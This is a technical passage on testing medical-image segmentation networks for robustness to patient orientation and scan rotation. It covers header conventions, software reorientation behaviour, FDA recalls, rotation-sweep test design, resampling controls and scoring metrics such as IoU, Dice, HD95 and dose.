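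Software packages handle tilted scans differently. NiBabel leaves the tilt in place and still labels the result RAS, because RAS only names the anatomical direction nearest each axis. The reordering function in Nilearn, a library for brain imaging, stops with an error if permuting the axes is not enough, unless the user asks it to interpolate. MRtrix3 silently permutes and flips the axes when it opens a file (*Axis realignment at image load*), so its users may never see the stored arrangement.

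#### What common segmentation packages do

nnU-Net leaves the choice to whoever trains the network. *nnUNet-v2 官方调用教程(节选关键内容)*, a Chinese repost of the version 2 documentation, lists several file readers, and only the one named NibabelIOWithReorient comes with a statement that it reorients images to RAS. If the developer names no reader, nnU-Net picks one automatically. The package also reorders axes by voxel spacing, according to the guide to its configuration files by nnU-Net, but spacing says nothing about which end of an axis is the head. nnU-Net's *Data format for Inference* requires new images to have exactly the same format as the training images. The safe assumption is that an nnU-Net model takes the array as stored unless its configuration file names the reorienting reader.

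MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging networks, provides reorientation as a separate transform, so it happens only if the developer added it to the pipeline. TotalSegmentator's public code has reoriented each scan to the nearest RAS arrangement before segmentation and reversed the step afterwards. Both projects change often, so a short experiment on the installed version is more reliable than a description of an earlier one. The tester stores one scan in several of the 48 possible arrangements, each with a correct header, and segments them all. If the software reorients properly, the masks match once they are back in patient coordinates. If they don't match, the fault is in the file handling, and someone running a rotation sweep would wrongly attribute it to the network.

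Giving all training scans the same orientation does not always improve a network. In Kitware's *ITK orient image filter in DNN training augmentation*, developers did this with their MRI scans, expecting higher accuracy, but accuracy fell. Their network rated image quality rather than segmenting images. Most of the scans were already in RAS orientation, and the few others may have acted as augmentation. The result is not a reason to avoid reorienting scans for a network already trained on one orientation.

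### What reorientation cannot repair

Reorientation relies on the header, so a wrong header can make it misorient a correctly stored array. Different faults leave different signs. The table assumes a network trained on RAS arrays and a patient with the usual anatomy.

| Fault in the header | Effect on the body in the array | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| LPS coordinates in place of RAS | Half-turn about the head-to-foot axis | Liver on the left, spine at the front |
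| "Supine" for a prone patient | The same half-turn | The same, but the table is next to the belly |
| "Head-first" for a feet-first supine patient | Half-turn about the front-to-back axis | Liver on the left, head at the foot end |
| Left–right axis reversed | Mirror image | Liver on the left, spine and head in place |
| Slice order reversed | Mirror image | Head at the foot end, liver and spine in place |

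In CT, the table under the patient is useful for checking orientation because it does not depend on the header. It touches the back of a supine patient and the front of a prone one, however the file stores the image. Gas and fluid levels give the same information when the table is out of view.

If the header doesn't record the orientation, software can only assume one, and some programs apply a default without warning. Rotating the image in a viewer may not help, because many viewers change only the display and leave the array unchanged.

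Even a correct header is not enough to account for posture. It has no entry for the angle of the neck, and reorienting a prone scan removes the 180° rotation but not the deformation of the soft tissue.

### Checks that do not rely on the header

The simplest check is to compare the scan with one of known orientation. The troubleshooting guide for RABIES, a package for rodent brain imaging, has users open a correctly oriented atlas in a second window and compare the positions of structures as well as the direction labels. The labels alone are not enough. In *Orientation of NLST data*, TS_UKE (2022) noticed that chest CT scans from a public challenge appeared flipped from front to back and asked the organisers whether the display or the data was at fault, which can't be determined using a single viewer.

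Software can make the comparison automatically by trying all 48 arrangements of the scan against an atlas and keeping the best match. Another option is an orientation classifier, a small network that predicts the arrangement of the axes. Labeling its training data takes little work because a person checks some scans by eye and a program stores each in all 48 arrangements. If the classifier's prediction differs from the header, a person reviews the scan. In nearly symmetric regions such as the head and legs, both methods can hardly distinguish an arrangement from its left–right mirror image. The classifier also can't detect that a patient is lying 20 degrees off straight, because its categories are quarter-turns and flips.

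In the trunk, the liver normally marks the right side. Its position alone can't separate a turned body from a mirrored one, but three directions together can. Let **l** point from the spine to the liver, **a** from the spine to the breastbone, and **h** from the pelvis to the chest, all measured along the axes of an array that should be RAS. Then

$$\det(\mathbf{l}, \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{h}) > 0$$

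for a normal body however it is turned, and the sign becomes negative if the file mirrors it. A few people do have their liver on the left (situs inversus), so a negative sign calls for a look at the patient's records, not for an automatic flip.

The check must locate the liver with a method that works on rotated scans. The heart network that Ankenbrand and colleagues examined tended to leave its mask on the usual side after the heart had moved to the other. If a liver network made the same error, scans whose recorded orientation is wrong would pass the check. Hospitals can run these checks on every incoming scan as part of the monitoring that a later section describes.

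### Orientation errors in commercial products

Three recall notices from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) show that orientation errors get into products on the market, though none involves a segmentation network failing.

Philips wrote to users of its Pinnacle3 radiotherapy planning software on 5 August 2025. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Pinnacle Radiation Therapy Planning System* (2025), a function that expands or shrinks an outlined region treated every patient as head-first supine, and the region could shift for patients positioned head-first prone, feet-first supine or feet-first prone. A planner who added 10 mm in front of an organ and 5 mm behind it could get the two margins swapped in a prone patient. The notice covers 810 units, 350 of them in the United States. Philips told customers to use the function only for head-first supine patients. This case is the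 closest to segmentation, because the function could introduce an error into a correct outline after the network had produced it.

Orientation errors can begin in the scanner itself. Philips' Incisive CT scanner has a function that selects the patient's orientation automatically, and the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Philips* (2023) warns that images could come out flipped or reversed, possibly leading to misdiagnosis or wrong treatment. Philips sent letters on 12 April 2023 asking users to correct the selection by hand where it disagreed with the preset protocol, and planned a software upgrade. The recall covers 7 units in the United States and 76 elsewhere. A segmentation network given such a scan would have received a misleading header, although the notice reports no such case.

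EchoPixel's True 3D Viewer could show a patient's left and right, front and back, or top and bottom the wrong way round. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TRUE 3D VIEWER SYSTEM* (2025) links the problem to Enhanced Multi-frame DICOM, a variant that stores many slices in one file, and lists nine systems. According to the notice, the firm initiated the recall on 11 April 2016, the FDA posted it on 21 May 2025, and the firm notified customers on 25 March 2026, ten months after the posting. The last date may be a typo for 2025 or a later update to the record, so the notice is poor evidence of how long the fault went uncorrected.

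The FDA lists software design as the cause of all three. The notices don't include the number of affected scans, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur. But they justify testing the whole path from scanner to treatment plan with patients in positions other than head-first supine, even if the network has passed its own tests.

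## Building a transformed test set

Once the headers check out, a tester can rotate scans on purpose and see how the network's masks respond. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the transformations that the clinic will meet, from its own records and from published ranges.
2. Choose the axes, the angles and the step between angles.
3. Apply each transformation to the scan and to its reference contour together.
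4. Run the network on the transformed scan.
5. Undo the transformation on the network's mask, so that the mask lies on the original scan again.

After step 4, the tester can compare the network's mask with the transformed reference contour. After step 5, the tester can compare the same mask with the untouched reference contour and with the network's mask of the original scan. TorchIO's *Transforms*, from the manual of an open-source library for medical images, describes the same sequence of transforming, segmenting and inverting as a way to collect several predictions for one scan. None of the steps requires access to the network's weights, so the procedure also works on a commercial product, as long as the tester can save the transformed scan in a file format the product accepts.

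### Choosing ranges, axes and angles

The Patient Position codes from a year of scans show how often patients lay prone or on their side, and the image orientation vectors show how often operators tilted the imaging plane. Someone has to measure the angle of the body itself on the images, for example as the angle between the horizontal and a line through both eyes. Published ranges, such as the 20 degrees that Diaz and colleagues give for ordinary placement, can fill gaps. But one of the 35 patients in the study by Brooks and colleagues had their neck flexed by 66 degrees, so it's worth extending a sweep well past the usual range.

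Published transformation ranges are scarce. In *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations*, Vaish, Meister and colleagues (2025) note the lack of quantitative studies for medical images. They set five severity levels for each of 14 transformations, including rotation, scaling and elastic deformation, based on the judgement of experienced MRI technicians. They warn that other datasets may need different values.

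*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead sets its five levels by image similarity. Its software searches for the parameter value that lowers the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images region by region, to a chosen range such as 0.70–0.79. This makes some sense for noise but not for rotation, because a plain round object can turn by any angle without lowering the SSIM, while a finely textured image loses similarity after a small turn. The same level can therefore correspond to quite different angles in different datasets, and those angles may not match how patients lie.

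Rotation axes are best defined by anatomy. Rotation about the head-to-foot axis imitates a patient rolling to one side, rotation about the left-to-right axis imitates nodding, and rotation about the front-to-back axis imitates leaning towards one shoulder. Each rotation needs testing in both directions because the organs are not symmetric.

Knowing which angles the network trained on also helps. Saragih (2026), in *Augmented Equivariant Mesh Networks for Anatomical Segmentation*, trained every network in the main comparison with rotations of up to 27 degrees, then tested them about one axis at 15 degrees, which is within the training range, and at 40 degrees, which is outside it. Further tests used random axes. Vaish and colleagues transformed only their test scans, but half of their training set-ups used nnU-Net's default augmentation, which includes rotation and scaling.

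The step size limits how precisely a sweep can locate a failure. The search settings in *Tasting the cake* (2021), a study of MRI networks, run from −90 to 90 degrees in steps of 18. If a network works at 18 degrees and fails at 36, this sweep can't show whether it works at 25. Steps of 5 degrees from −30 to 30 about each of three axes need 37 runs per scan, including one without rotation. At 30 seconds per run, 30 scans take about nine hours. A tester can also start with coarse steps and add finer ones where the score begins to drop.

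Software settings can easily produce the wrong rotation. In TorchIO's *RandomAffine*, a single value of 15 draws a random angle between −15 and 15 degrees for each of the three axes. Setting both limits to 15 fixes the angle but still rotates the scan about all three axes, for a combined rotation of 25 to 27 degrees, depending on the order in which the rotations are applied. For a sweep about one axis, the tester has to set limits for each axis separately. MONAI takes angles in radians, so entering 15 rotates the scan by 859 degrees, which is equivalent to 139 degrees.

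The direction of a shift also depends on the array's orientation. With a shift of (10, 20, 30), TorchIO moves the contents of an RAS array 10 mm to the right, 20 mm forward and 30 mm up. In an array whose axes point backwards, down and to the right, the same setting moves them 10 mm back, 20 mm down and 30 mm to the right. Reorienting all scans to a common orientation before the test avoids this inconsistency.

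### Rotating the scan and its reference contour

A rotation R about a centre c moves a point x to

$$x' = R(x - c) + c,$$

which SplineOps' *Affine* writes out for two dimensions. Choosing another centre only adds a shift, but the shift can be large. A point at distance r from the centre moves by 2r sin(θ/2), so a 20-degree rotation moves an organ 100 mm away by 35 mm. TorchIO rotates about the image centre by default and can instead use the origin of the scanner's coordinates. If that origin lies 300 mm from the organ, the organ moves by 104 mm and may leave the image.

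Rotating the scan about the organ's centre tests orientation with little change in the organ's position. To test position alone, the tester can shift the unrotated scan until the organ is where a rotation about the image centre would have put it.

#### Two or three dimensions

Rotating every axial slice in its own plane by the same angle is equivalent to rotating the whole body about the head-to-foot axis. Tissue stays in its original slice, so the software only interpolates within slices. This simulates a patient rolling to one side, but not nodding or leaning, which move tissue from one slice to another. Simulating those movements requires a three-dimensional rotation, even if the network works slice by slice.

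In three dimensions, the software has to calculate in millimetres. Suppose the voxels measure 1 × 1 × 5 mm, and an organ 50 mm tall spans 10 slices. If a program rotates the scan 90° about the left–right axis using voxel numbers alone and keeps the old voxel sizes, those 10 voxels now run front to back at 1 mm each, which shrinks the organ's 50 mm length to 10 mm. MONAI's rotation function works on the voxel grid, so the tester should resample to cubic voxels before using it. Resampling doesn't restore detail that thick slices never recorded, and rotating about the left–right axis turns the direction of lowest resolution relative to the image grid. A drop in the score may therefore partly reflect slice thickness.

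#### Interpolation

TorchIO uses linear interpolation for images by default, a weighted average in which closer voxels count more. For masks, it uses nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the label of the closest original voxel. Averaging labels would be wrong because the numbers only identify structures. If 2 stands for the liver and 6 for the stomach, their average is 4, which might stand for the left kidney. For the same reason, the software must treat the network's output as a label map when the tester undoes the transformation. The tester can also linearly interpolate a separate mask for each organ and keep the voxels above one half, which usually gives smoother borders.

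Interpolation also smooths the rotated image slightly. A value interpolated halfway between two voxels with independent noise has 29% less noise than either. The 0-degree scan in a sweep isn't smoothed this way, so part of the drop in score at the first angle may come from the smoothing.

#### Fill values and cropping

When a square image is rotated by 45 degrees inside a frame of the same size, 17% of the frame has no source pixels, and the software must fill those corners. On the CT scale, water is 0 and air is −1000, so filling with 0 makes the corners look like water instead of air. TorchIO uses the lowest value in the image unless the user chooses the mean of the border, a thresholded version of it, or a fixed number. The lowest value usually works for CT, but some scanners mark the area outside their circular field of view with a number far below air, and filling with that number can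 cause errors in a network that normalises brightness over the whole image. MONAI repeats the border voxels by default, which stretches the shoulders or abdomen into streaks wherever the body touches the edge. For masks, the fill value should be 0, the background label.

Rotation also moves the scan's original corners out of the frame, sometimes along with part or all of an organ. MONAI keeps the frame size by default, but it can enlarge the frame to hold the whole rotated image. At 20 degrees, a square frame has to be 28% wider. The larger input can itself affect the score, as it did with one of the heart networks that Ankenbrand and colleagues examined. The tester can avoid this by padding every scan, including the unrotated one, to the size that the largest angle requires. If the organs fit inside a central circle, blanking everything outside it in every version also keeps the corners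 identical. Either way, comparing the volume of the reference mask before and after rotation shows whether part of the organ has been lost.

### Shifts, scaling, shear, reflection and elastic deformation

Shifting an image simulates a patient lying further up the table or off to one side. *Structured Spectral Graph Representation Learning for Multi-label Abnormality Analysis* (2025) tests CT classifiers with such shifts along the head-to-foot axis. For segmentation, shifts also reveal the kind of centre bias that Lin and colleagues found.

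Scaling imitates differences in body size or a wrong voxel size in the file header. *Tasting the cake* uses scaling factors from 0.5 to 2.5, but no patient's head is 2.5 times the usual size. Such extreme factors may help to compare networks, but a clinic has no reason to test them unless its files contain errors that large.

Shear imitates the distortion that comes from stacking tilted-gantry CT slices without correcting for the tilt. At a tilt of 20 degrees, slices shift by 0.36 mm per millimetre of height, which adds up to 73 mm over a 200 mm head scan. TorchIO's RandomAffine has no shear setting, so the tester has to supply the matrix another way.

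Reflection imitates a file with a reversed axis. TorchIO can flip a scan along a named anatomical axis such as left–right, which is safer than using an axis number if the array orientation is uncertain. Saragih reflected only the brain aneurysm models and excluded the livers and teeth, because their labels depend on left and right. To test how a network handles mirrored files, a tester should also include paired organs and check whether the network swaps their left and right labels.

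Elastic deformation, which imitates soft tissue changing shape, is hard to undo exactly. TorchIO's *Affine* inverts the affine part of a transformation exactly but approximates the inverse of the elastic part by reversing the sign of each displacement. Suppose a point at 100 mm moves by 10 mm to 110 mm, where the displacement is only 8 mm. Reversing the sign moves it back to 102 mm, a 2 mm error that the network didn't cause. Elastic tests are therefore better done by comparing masks on the deformed scan and skipping step 5.

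### Controls for resampling and file handling

#### Exact quarter-turns

Rotating an image with square pixels by 90 degrees requires no interpolation, so resampling can't explain a failure. Xiong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) chose this angle for that reason in *Circle Representation for Medical Instance Object Segmentation*. They rotated microscope images, turned the resulting masks back, and compared them with the manual outlines. They call the result a Rotation Consistency Score, although it measures agreement with the manual outlines, not between the model's predictions on the original and rotated images.

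Quarter-turns isolate the network's response to rotation, but they are weak evidence of how it handles small angles. A network that fails at 90 degrees may still correctly segment scans of patients who lie 10 degrees off straight.

#### A mask rotated forth and back

To measure the loss from resampling, the tester rotates the reference mask, rotates it back, and computes its IoU with the original, without running a network. For example, rotating a 3 × 3 pixel mask by 45 degrees about its centre with nearest-neighbour interpolation produces a diamond of 13 pixels. Rotating the diamond back gives the original 9 pixels plus one extra pixel at the middle of each side, so the IoU is 9/13 ≈ 0.69.

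If a network's mask for such a small structure also scores 0.69 after a 45-degree rotation, the rotation may not have made the network's segmentation any worse. Scores for larger organs drop much less because the errors stay near the border. The control should therefore cover every organ and every angle in the sweep.

The control is only an approximate correction because it resamples the mask twice, while the network's mask is resampled only once, and because it doesn't account for the smoothing that rotation causes in the image. To check the effect of this smoothing, the tester can rotate the scan forward and back, segment it, and compare the result with the mask from the untouched scan.

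#### The same turn with a correct and an incorrect header

After rotating an image array, a tester can update the affine matrix in the header or leave it unchanged. If the original matrix is M and voxel i of the new array comes from voxel Qi of the old one, the correct new matrix is MQ. With MQ, only the array orientation has changed, whereas keeping M makes the file describe a patient whose body has turned relative to the recorded axes.

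Both cases occur in hospitals. If the operator selects the right position for a patient lying on the left side, the header accounts for the quarter-turn. If the operator leaves the setting at "supine", it doesn't. Comparing the results for an exact quarter-turn shows where a failure comes from:

| Masks with the header updated | Masks with the old header | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The network tolerates the turn |
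| Good | Poor | The software reorients correctly, but the network does not tolerate the turn |
| Poor | Poor | The software ignores the header, and the network does not tolerate the turn |
| Poor | Good | The software makes an error when it reorients the scan or returns the mask |

The comparison is less informative at angles such as 20 degrees because many programs leave an oblique tilt in the array even when the header records it.

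Without this control, a tester can get a perfect result by accident. TorchIO's RandomAffine moves the image contents within an unchanged frame, so the header stays the same. MONAI can update the affine matrix along with the array. If the tester saves a quarter-turned scan from MONAI and the product reorients it on loading, the network receives an upright scan. The test then appears to show that the network tolerates quarter-turns.

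### Simulated rotation and real patients in unusual positions

Simulating rotation needs no new scans or outlines. The comparison is also paired, with the same patient at every angle, so differences in anatomy or image quality between patients can't explain a drop in the score. But rotating the array doesn't change the tissue's shape, as turning a real patient would. It also rotates the table, which stays underneath the patient in a real scan, so a network that uses the table as a landmark may behave differently on simulated and real rotations.

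Real scans include all of this, but they are few, and the patients often differ in other ways. Highton, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation*, give the example of someone who enters the scanner in an unusual position because of a spinal injury. If the network fails on that scan, the cause may be the injury rather than the position. The reference contours may also be less certain, since clinicians have less practice at outlining organs that have sagged or shifted. Having two clinicians outline the same scans independently would show how closely experts agree, and a network can't reasonably be expected to agree with either of them much more closely than that.

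Simulation can help to explain a failure on a real scan. In the earlier notation, a prone scan is roughly R(Dx), with D for the change in tissue shape. Undoing the half-turn R leaves Dx, the prone patient's tissue in the usual orientation. This gives four scans to compare:

| | Supine tissue shape | Prone tissue shape |
|---|---|---|
| Usual orientation | Supine scan, x | Prone scan rotated back, Dx |
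| Half-turn | Supine scan rotated, Rx | Prone scan, R(Dx) |

If the network fails on both scans in the lower row and succeeds on both in the upper row, orientation is the main problem, and reorientation may solve it. If it fails on both scans with the prone tissue shape, reorientation won't be enough. The comparison works best when x and R(Dx) come from the same person. CT colonography, an examination of the large bowel, is a good source of such pairs because it routinely includes supine and prone scans of each patient.

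Simulation is the practical way for a clinic to test a wide range of angles, and the clinic can check the simulated results with even a small set of real scans. Good simulated results alone are weak evidence of how a model will perform on prone patients or strongly bent necks, where D is large.

### Existing tools

TorchIO and MONAI provide the transformations, and the misas library also scores the output at each step. Other tools handle more of the testing, but few focus on rotation.

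Highton and colleagues designed their 2024 framework for hospitals that want to test a commercial product with a few annotated CT scans of their own. It uses only the product's inputs and outputs. The software converts each scan to X-ray attenuation, removes the existing noise, simulates the scanner's measurements, and reconstructs a new image with more noise or with streaks from a metal implant. To simulate motion, it rotates all slices above or below a chosen point about the head-to-foot axis. One version places this point 10 mm below the organ or lesion and increases the angle, while another keeps the angle at 10 degrees and moves the point closer. This imitates a patient who moves during the scan. A tester would have to add whole-body rotation to imitate a patient who lies crookedly throughout.

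The framework also weights noise levels by how often they occur in a dataset. In a set of lung scans, noise with a standard deviation of 10 units got a weight of 0.221, 50 units got 0.006, and the strongest levels got 0. Weighting angles the same way would give an average that reflects how often each angle occurs in a clinic, but the patient with the 66-degree neck angle would barely affect it.

*SEG-RobustEye* (Popa, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool for networks that segment endoscopy images. The tool extends ProactiV, an earlier framework for studying how image-to-image networks respond to transformed inputs. Developers can view results for a whole dataset, a subgroup of images or a single image, and search for image features associated with failures. The evaluation was a proof of concept with developers on endoscopy cases. The tool is more useful for finding why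 a network fails than for deciding whether a hospital should accept that network.

The newer benchmarks cover many kinds of image damage. Cui and colleagues include rotation, scaling and shifts among 40 perturbations, but their summary scores average these with noise, blur and compression, so the average could hide a severe weakness to rotation. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) tests 12 types of corruption, such as noise, motion and compression, but none of them rotates the image, so a high score doesn't show whether a model can handle changes in patient position.

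## Scoring the test

After each run of a rotation sweep, the tester has three masks of the same organ, all aligned with the original scan. A is the reference mask, and B₀ is the network's mask of the original scan. To get the third mask, B_θ, the tester rotates the scan by an angle θ, runs the network on it, and rotates the resulting mask back. In the earlier notation, B₀ = f(x) and B_θ = T⁻¹f(Tx). Comparing B_θ with A measures accuracy, while comparing it with B₀ measures self-consistency, the agreement between the network's two outputs.

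### Accuracy and self-consistency

Accuracy measured on the turned scan itself, against the turned reference mask, differs only by the resampling loss described in the previous section.

Self-consistency needs no reference contour, so a hospital can compute it on thousands of scans that nobody has outlined. It can't show on its own whether the masks are right, because a network that always returns an empty mask is perfectly consistent. The Dice formula in *Text-Guided Medical Image Segmentation via Residual Aggregation and Dense Alignment Representations* (2026) adds a small constant ε to the numerator and denominator, a common way to avoid dividing by zero, so two empty masks score ε/ε = 1. The same network would score 0 against the reference contour, as *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) points out for a classifier that predicts only background.

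Real networks can also be consistent without being very accurate. Xu and colleagues built a U-Net that is exactly equivariant under quarter-turns and tested it on photographs of retinal vessels. Turning an image by any number of quarter-turns turned the mask with it and changed nothing else, but the masks' IoU with the reference masks was only 0.70. An ordinary U-Net had an IoU of 0.66 on upright images and 0.64 after a quarter-turn. The equivariant network was therefore also more accurate in this test, but showing that required the reference masks.

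Some studies base claims of robustness only on whether a network's outputs agree with each other. In *Robust Real-time Segmentation of Bio-Morphological Features in Human Cherenkov Imaging during Radiotherapy*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) segmented veins in Cherenkov images, which record the faint light that tissue gives off under a radiotherapy beam. They rotated the test images by 90 and 180 degrees and compared the resulting masks with the network's masks of the unrotated images. The mean Dice scores were 0.83 and 0.84, which they took as evidence that the network generalises well to rotation. The scores show that the masks stayed broadly similar, but not that either mask followed the veins. A Dice score of 0.83 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.71. That is a noticeable change for a rotation that needs no interpolation, although even small differences can greatly reduce the overlap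 between masks of thin structures.

Self-consistency is more informative if the tester already knows the accuracy on upright scans. The quantity 1 − IoU is a true distance between masks, so going from one mask to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. It follows that

$$\text{IoU}(A,B_0) + \text{IoU}(B_0,B_\theta) - 1 \;\le\; \text{IoU}(A,B_\theta) \;\le\; 1 - \big|\text{IoU}(A,B_0) - \text{IoU}(B_0,B_\theta)\big|.$$

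If the upright IoU is 0.90 and the self-consistency is 0.85, the IoU on the turned scan is at least 0.75. With the same upright IoU and a self-consistency of 0.30, the IoU on the turned scan is at most 0.40. Both limits also hold for averages over the same scans. They don't hold for Dice scores, so the tester has to convert each scan's Dice score to IoU first. A hospital could use self-consistency to search a large archive for angles at which the masks change, and then ask clinicians to outline only some of those scans.

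### A mask that does not turn with the scan

The heart network that Ankenbrand and colleagues examined tended to leave its mask on the side where the heart had been before the scan was rotated. If a network segments the upright scan perfectly but returns the same mask in the same place after a rotation, how far its score falls depends on the shape and position of the organ.

Take a disc with a radius r of 20 pixels whose centre lies 60 pixels from the centre of rotation. A rotation by θ moves the disc by d = 120 sin(θ/2), which is 10.5 pixels at 10 degrees. The area that the disc shares with its old position is

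$$|A \cap B| = 2r^2 \arccos\frac{d}{2r} - \frac{d}{2}\sqrt{4r^2 - d^2},$$

or 843 pixels at 10 degrees. Each disc has an area of 1,257 pixels, so the IoU is 843/(2 × 1,257 − 843) = 0.50 and the Dice score is 843/1,257 = 0.67. The table also shows an ellipse that is twice as long as it is wide and lies exactly on the centre of rotation.

| Rotation | Disc: IoU | Disc: Dice | Disc: HD95 (pixels) | Centred ellipse: IoU |
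|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10° | 0.50 | 0.67 | 10 | 0.85 |
| 20° | 0.23 | 0.37 | 21 | 0.72 |
| 30° | 0.07 | 0.12 | 31 | 0.63 |
| 40° | 0 | 0 | 41 | 0.56 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 85 | 0.42 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 120 | 1.00 |

After a 180-degree rotation, the ellipse covers its original position, so a network that ignored the rotation would still get a perfect score. The same would happen at every angle with a round lesion in the centre of the image. The score also depends on the shape's position. If the disc's centre were 20 pixels from the centre of rotation instead of 60, its IoU at 10 degrees would be 0.80.

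A tester can calculate these values for real organs without running a network, by comparing each reference mask with its rotated copy. If the network's score at some angle is close to the value for that angle, its predicted mask probably did not rotate with the image. If the value is close to 1, that angle is a poor test for that organ.

### Published measures of rotation

Researchers have used the name "rotation consistency" for both comparisons. In *CircleNet* (2020) and *Circle Representation for Medical Object Detection* (2021), two papers on finding glomeruli (the filtering units of the kidney) in microscope images, it means self-consistency. The software rotates the image by 90 degrees, maps the new detections back to the original orientation, and counts those that overlap a detection in the original image with an IoU above 0.5. It then divides this count by the average number of detections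 in the two images. With 90 detections before rotation, 110 after and 80 matches, the ratio is 80/100 = 0.80. The four detectors in the 2021 paper scored between 0.833 and 0.886. A glomerulus that a detector misses in both images doesn't lower the ratio.

The Rotation Consistency Score of Xiong and colleagues appears to measure accuracy on rotated images, so it must be compared with the Dice score on upright images to show the effect of rotation. On glomeruli, their network CircleSnake had a Dice score of 0.828 and a consistency score of 0.796, while an older network, DeepSnake, had 0.801 and 0.793. If the consistency score is itself a Dice score, as the closeness of the values suggests, CircleSnake was slightly more accurate on the rotated images but lost 0.032 to the rotation, while DeepSnake lost only 0.008.

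Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Imaging Biomarkers for Robust Unsupervised Segmentation of Histopathology*, measured agreement across 12 rotations. They turned images of prostate tissue in steps of 30 degrees and had each network, together with a clustering algorithm, divide every version into three groups of pixels. Then they turned the results back and calculated how consistently each pixel kept its label. One of their measures was Cohen's kappa, which corrects the share of matching labels p_o for the share p_e that would match by chance:

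$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Within single patients, kappa was 0.90 for the study's equivariant network and 0.82 for an ordinary one. These scores use no reference contour, and they rose when the researchers divided the pixels into fewer groups. With only one group, every pixel would keep its label at every angle. In a separate comparison with pathologists' labels, the equivariant network had a Dice score of 0.91 and the ordinary one 0.83. A single score for 12 rotations also can't show which angles cause problems. E2CNN, an earlier equivariant design in the same study, gave stable results at some angles but substantially different results at the angles between them.

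Xu and colleagues proposed the Rotation Difference (RD), the share of all pixels in the image whose label changes after a rotation:

$$\text{RD} = \frac{\text{number of pixels with a different label}}{\text{width} \times \text{height}}.$$

The paper's printed formula for RD omits the step of turning the output back, but its equivariant network could only have reached an RD of 0 if that step was included. RD's weakness is that it counts the background. Suppose a network finds a 1,000-pixel organ in an upright image of 256 × 256 pixels and misses it completely in the turned image. Only 1,000 of 65,536 pixels have changed, so RD is 1.5%, while the IoU is 0. If the tester pads the same image to 512 × 512 pixels, RD falls to 0.4%. Kappa doesn't have this problem. In the unpadded image, 98.5% of the labels match, but that is exactly the share expected by chance when one mask is empty, so κ is 0.

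For the same reason, RD values from different datasets aren't comparable. On satellite images of lakes and rivers, a quarter-turn changed 3.9% of the pixels in the ordinary U-Net's output and lowered its IoU by 0.8 percentage points. On retinal vessels it changed 2.2% of the pixels and lowered the IoU by 2.1 points.

*Noise Stability and Rotational Equivariance of Image-Induced Hamiltonian Spectra* (2026) defines the "equivariance gap" as 1 − IoU between the mask of the rotated image and the rotated mask of the original, so a missed organ gives the maximum gap of 1. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) compares the class probabilities at each pixel using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ), and leaves out pixels that the rotation has moved out of the image. This measure can show a loss of confidence before the mask changes. But like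 RD, it averages over the background, and it cannot be used on products that export only finished outlines, because it needs the probabilities.

### What overlap scores miss

In the table above, the disc's IoU stays at 0 from 40 degrees onwards, while HD95 rises from 41 to 120 pixels. An HD95 that grows with the angle, as it does here, suggests that the mask did not rotate with the image, while a constant HD95 of a few millimetres suggests ordinary border errors.

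For the disc at 10 degrees, two thirds of the mask lies in the right place, so the Dice score is 0.67. With pixels of 1 mm and a tolerance of 2 mm, surface Dice is only 0.13, because 87% of the outline is more than 2 mm from where it should be.

*MS-DKC* (2026) lists broken connections among the errors that barely change overlap scores. If a vessel is 3 pixels wide and 200 pixels long, and the network's mask has a gap 2 pixels long halfway along it, the Dice score is still 0.995. Surface Dice with a tolerance of 2 pixels and HD95 also barely change, because every point on one outline is still close to the other. For vessels, the tester should therefore also count the connected pieces in the mask.

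Distance scores vary between software tools, so a tester should use the same tool and version at every angle. The tester should also put every mask in the same orientation and on the same grid before scoring. *Segment Any Tumour* (2025) does this by reorienting each mask to match the reference and resampling it with nearest-neighbour interpolation.

#### Dose

In radiotherapy, the consequences of a segmentation error depend on where the beam goes. To measure them, a planner makes a treatment plan from the network's masks and calculates the dose it delivers inside the reference contours. Suppose the dose falls by 4 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) per millimetre between the tumour and the brainstem. If the brainstem mask ends 3 mm short on that side, the tissue it misses can receive up to 12 Gy more than the highest dose calculated inside the mask. The same 3 mm error on the far side,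 where the dose hardly varies, makes almost no difference, even if the Dice score, surface Dice and HD95 are the same for both errors.

A quicker method keeps an existing treatment plan and compares the mean and maximum dose inside the two masks, but it doesn't show how a planner would have shaped the beam around a wrong mask. Both methods depend on the treatment plan, so a small dose error in one patient is weak evidence that the mask would be harmless in another. Dose is best reported alongside the geometric scores.

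#### Small structures and paired organs

A network can miss many small lesions and keep an excellent Dice score. If a mask is perfect except that it omits a share m of the total lesion volume, then

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2(1-m)}{2-m} = 1 - \frac{m}{2-m}.$$

*Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (Luu, Pavlovskiy and Tuchinov, 2026) cites evidence that in multiple sclerosis, lesions smaller than 10 mm² make up nearly 20% of all lesions but only about 1% of the total lesion load. A network could miss all of them and still have a Dice score of about 0.995. The share of lesions found is a separate score that can change while Dice doesn't. With a different training objective, the paper's network found 87.3% of small lesions instead of 79.6%, at a comparable Dice score.

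Small organs have the opposite problem, because border errors and resampling lower their overlap scores more. Self-consistency scores depend on size too. *Self-Validated Learning for Particle Separation* (2025), a study of particles rather than organs, accepts a mask if its Dice score between reshuffled scans is at least 0.9, and notes that surface errors affect large particles less. Averaging over a brain and two cochleas therefore combines scores that aren't comparable, so a tester should report each structure separately.

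The same applies to paired organs. If a network outlines both kidneys perfectly but swaps their labels, each kidney has an IoU of 0, while a combined "kidneys" label has an IoU of 1. To identify the swap, the tester can also compare the mask named "left" with the right reference mask, and the mask named "right" with the left one. High scores in this comparison mean that the network outlined the organs correctly but named them wrongly. In a rotation test, this may point to a mirrored array rather than a failure to recognise the organ.

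### Missing masks, averages and failure rates

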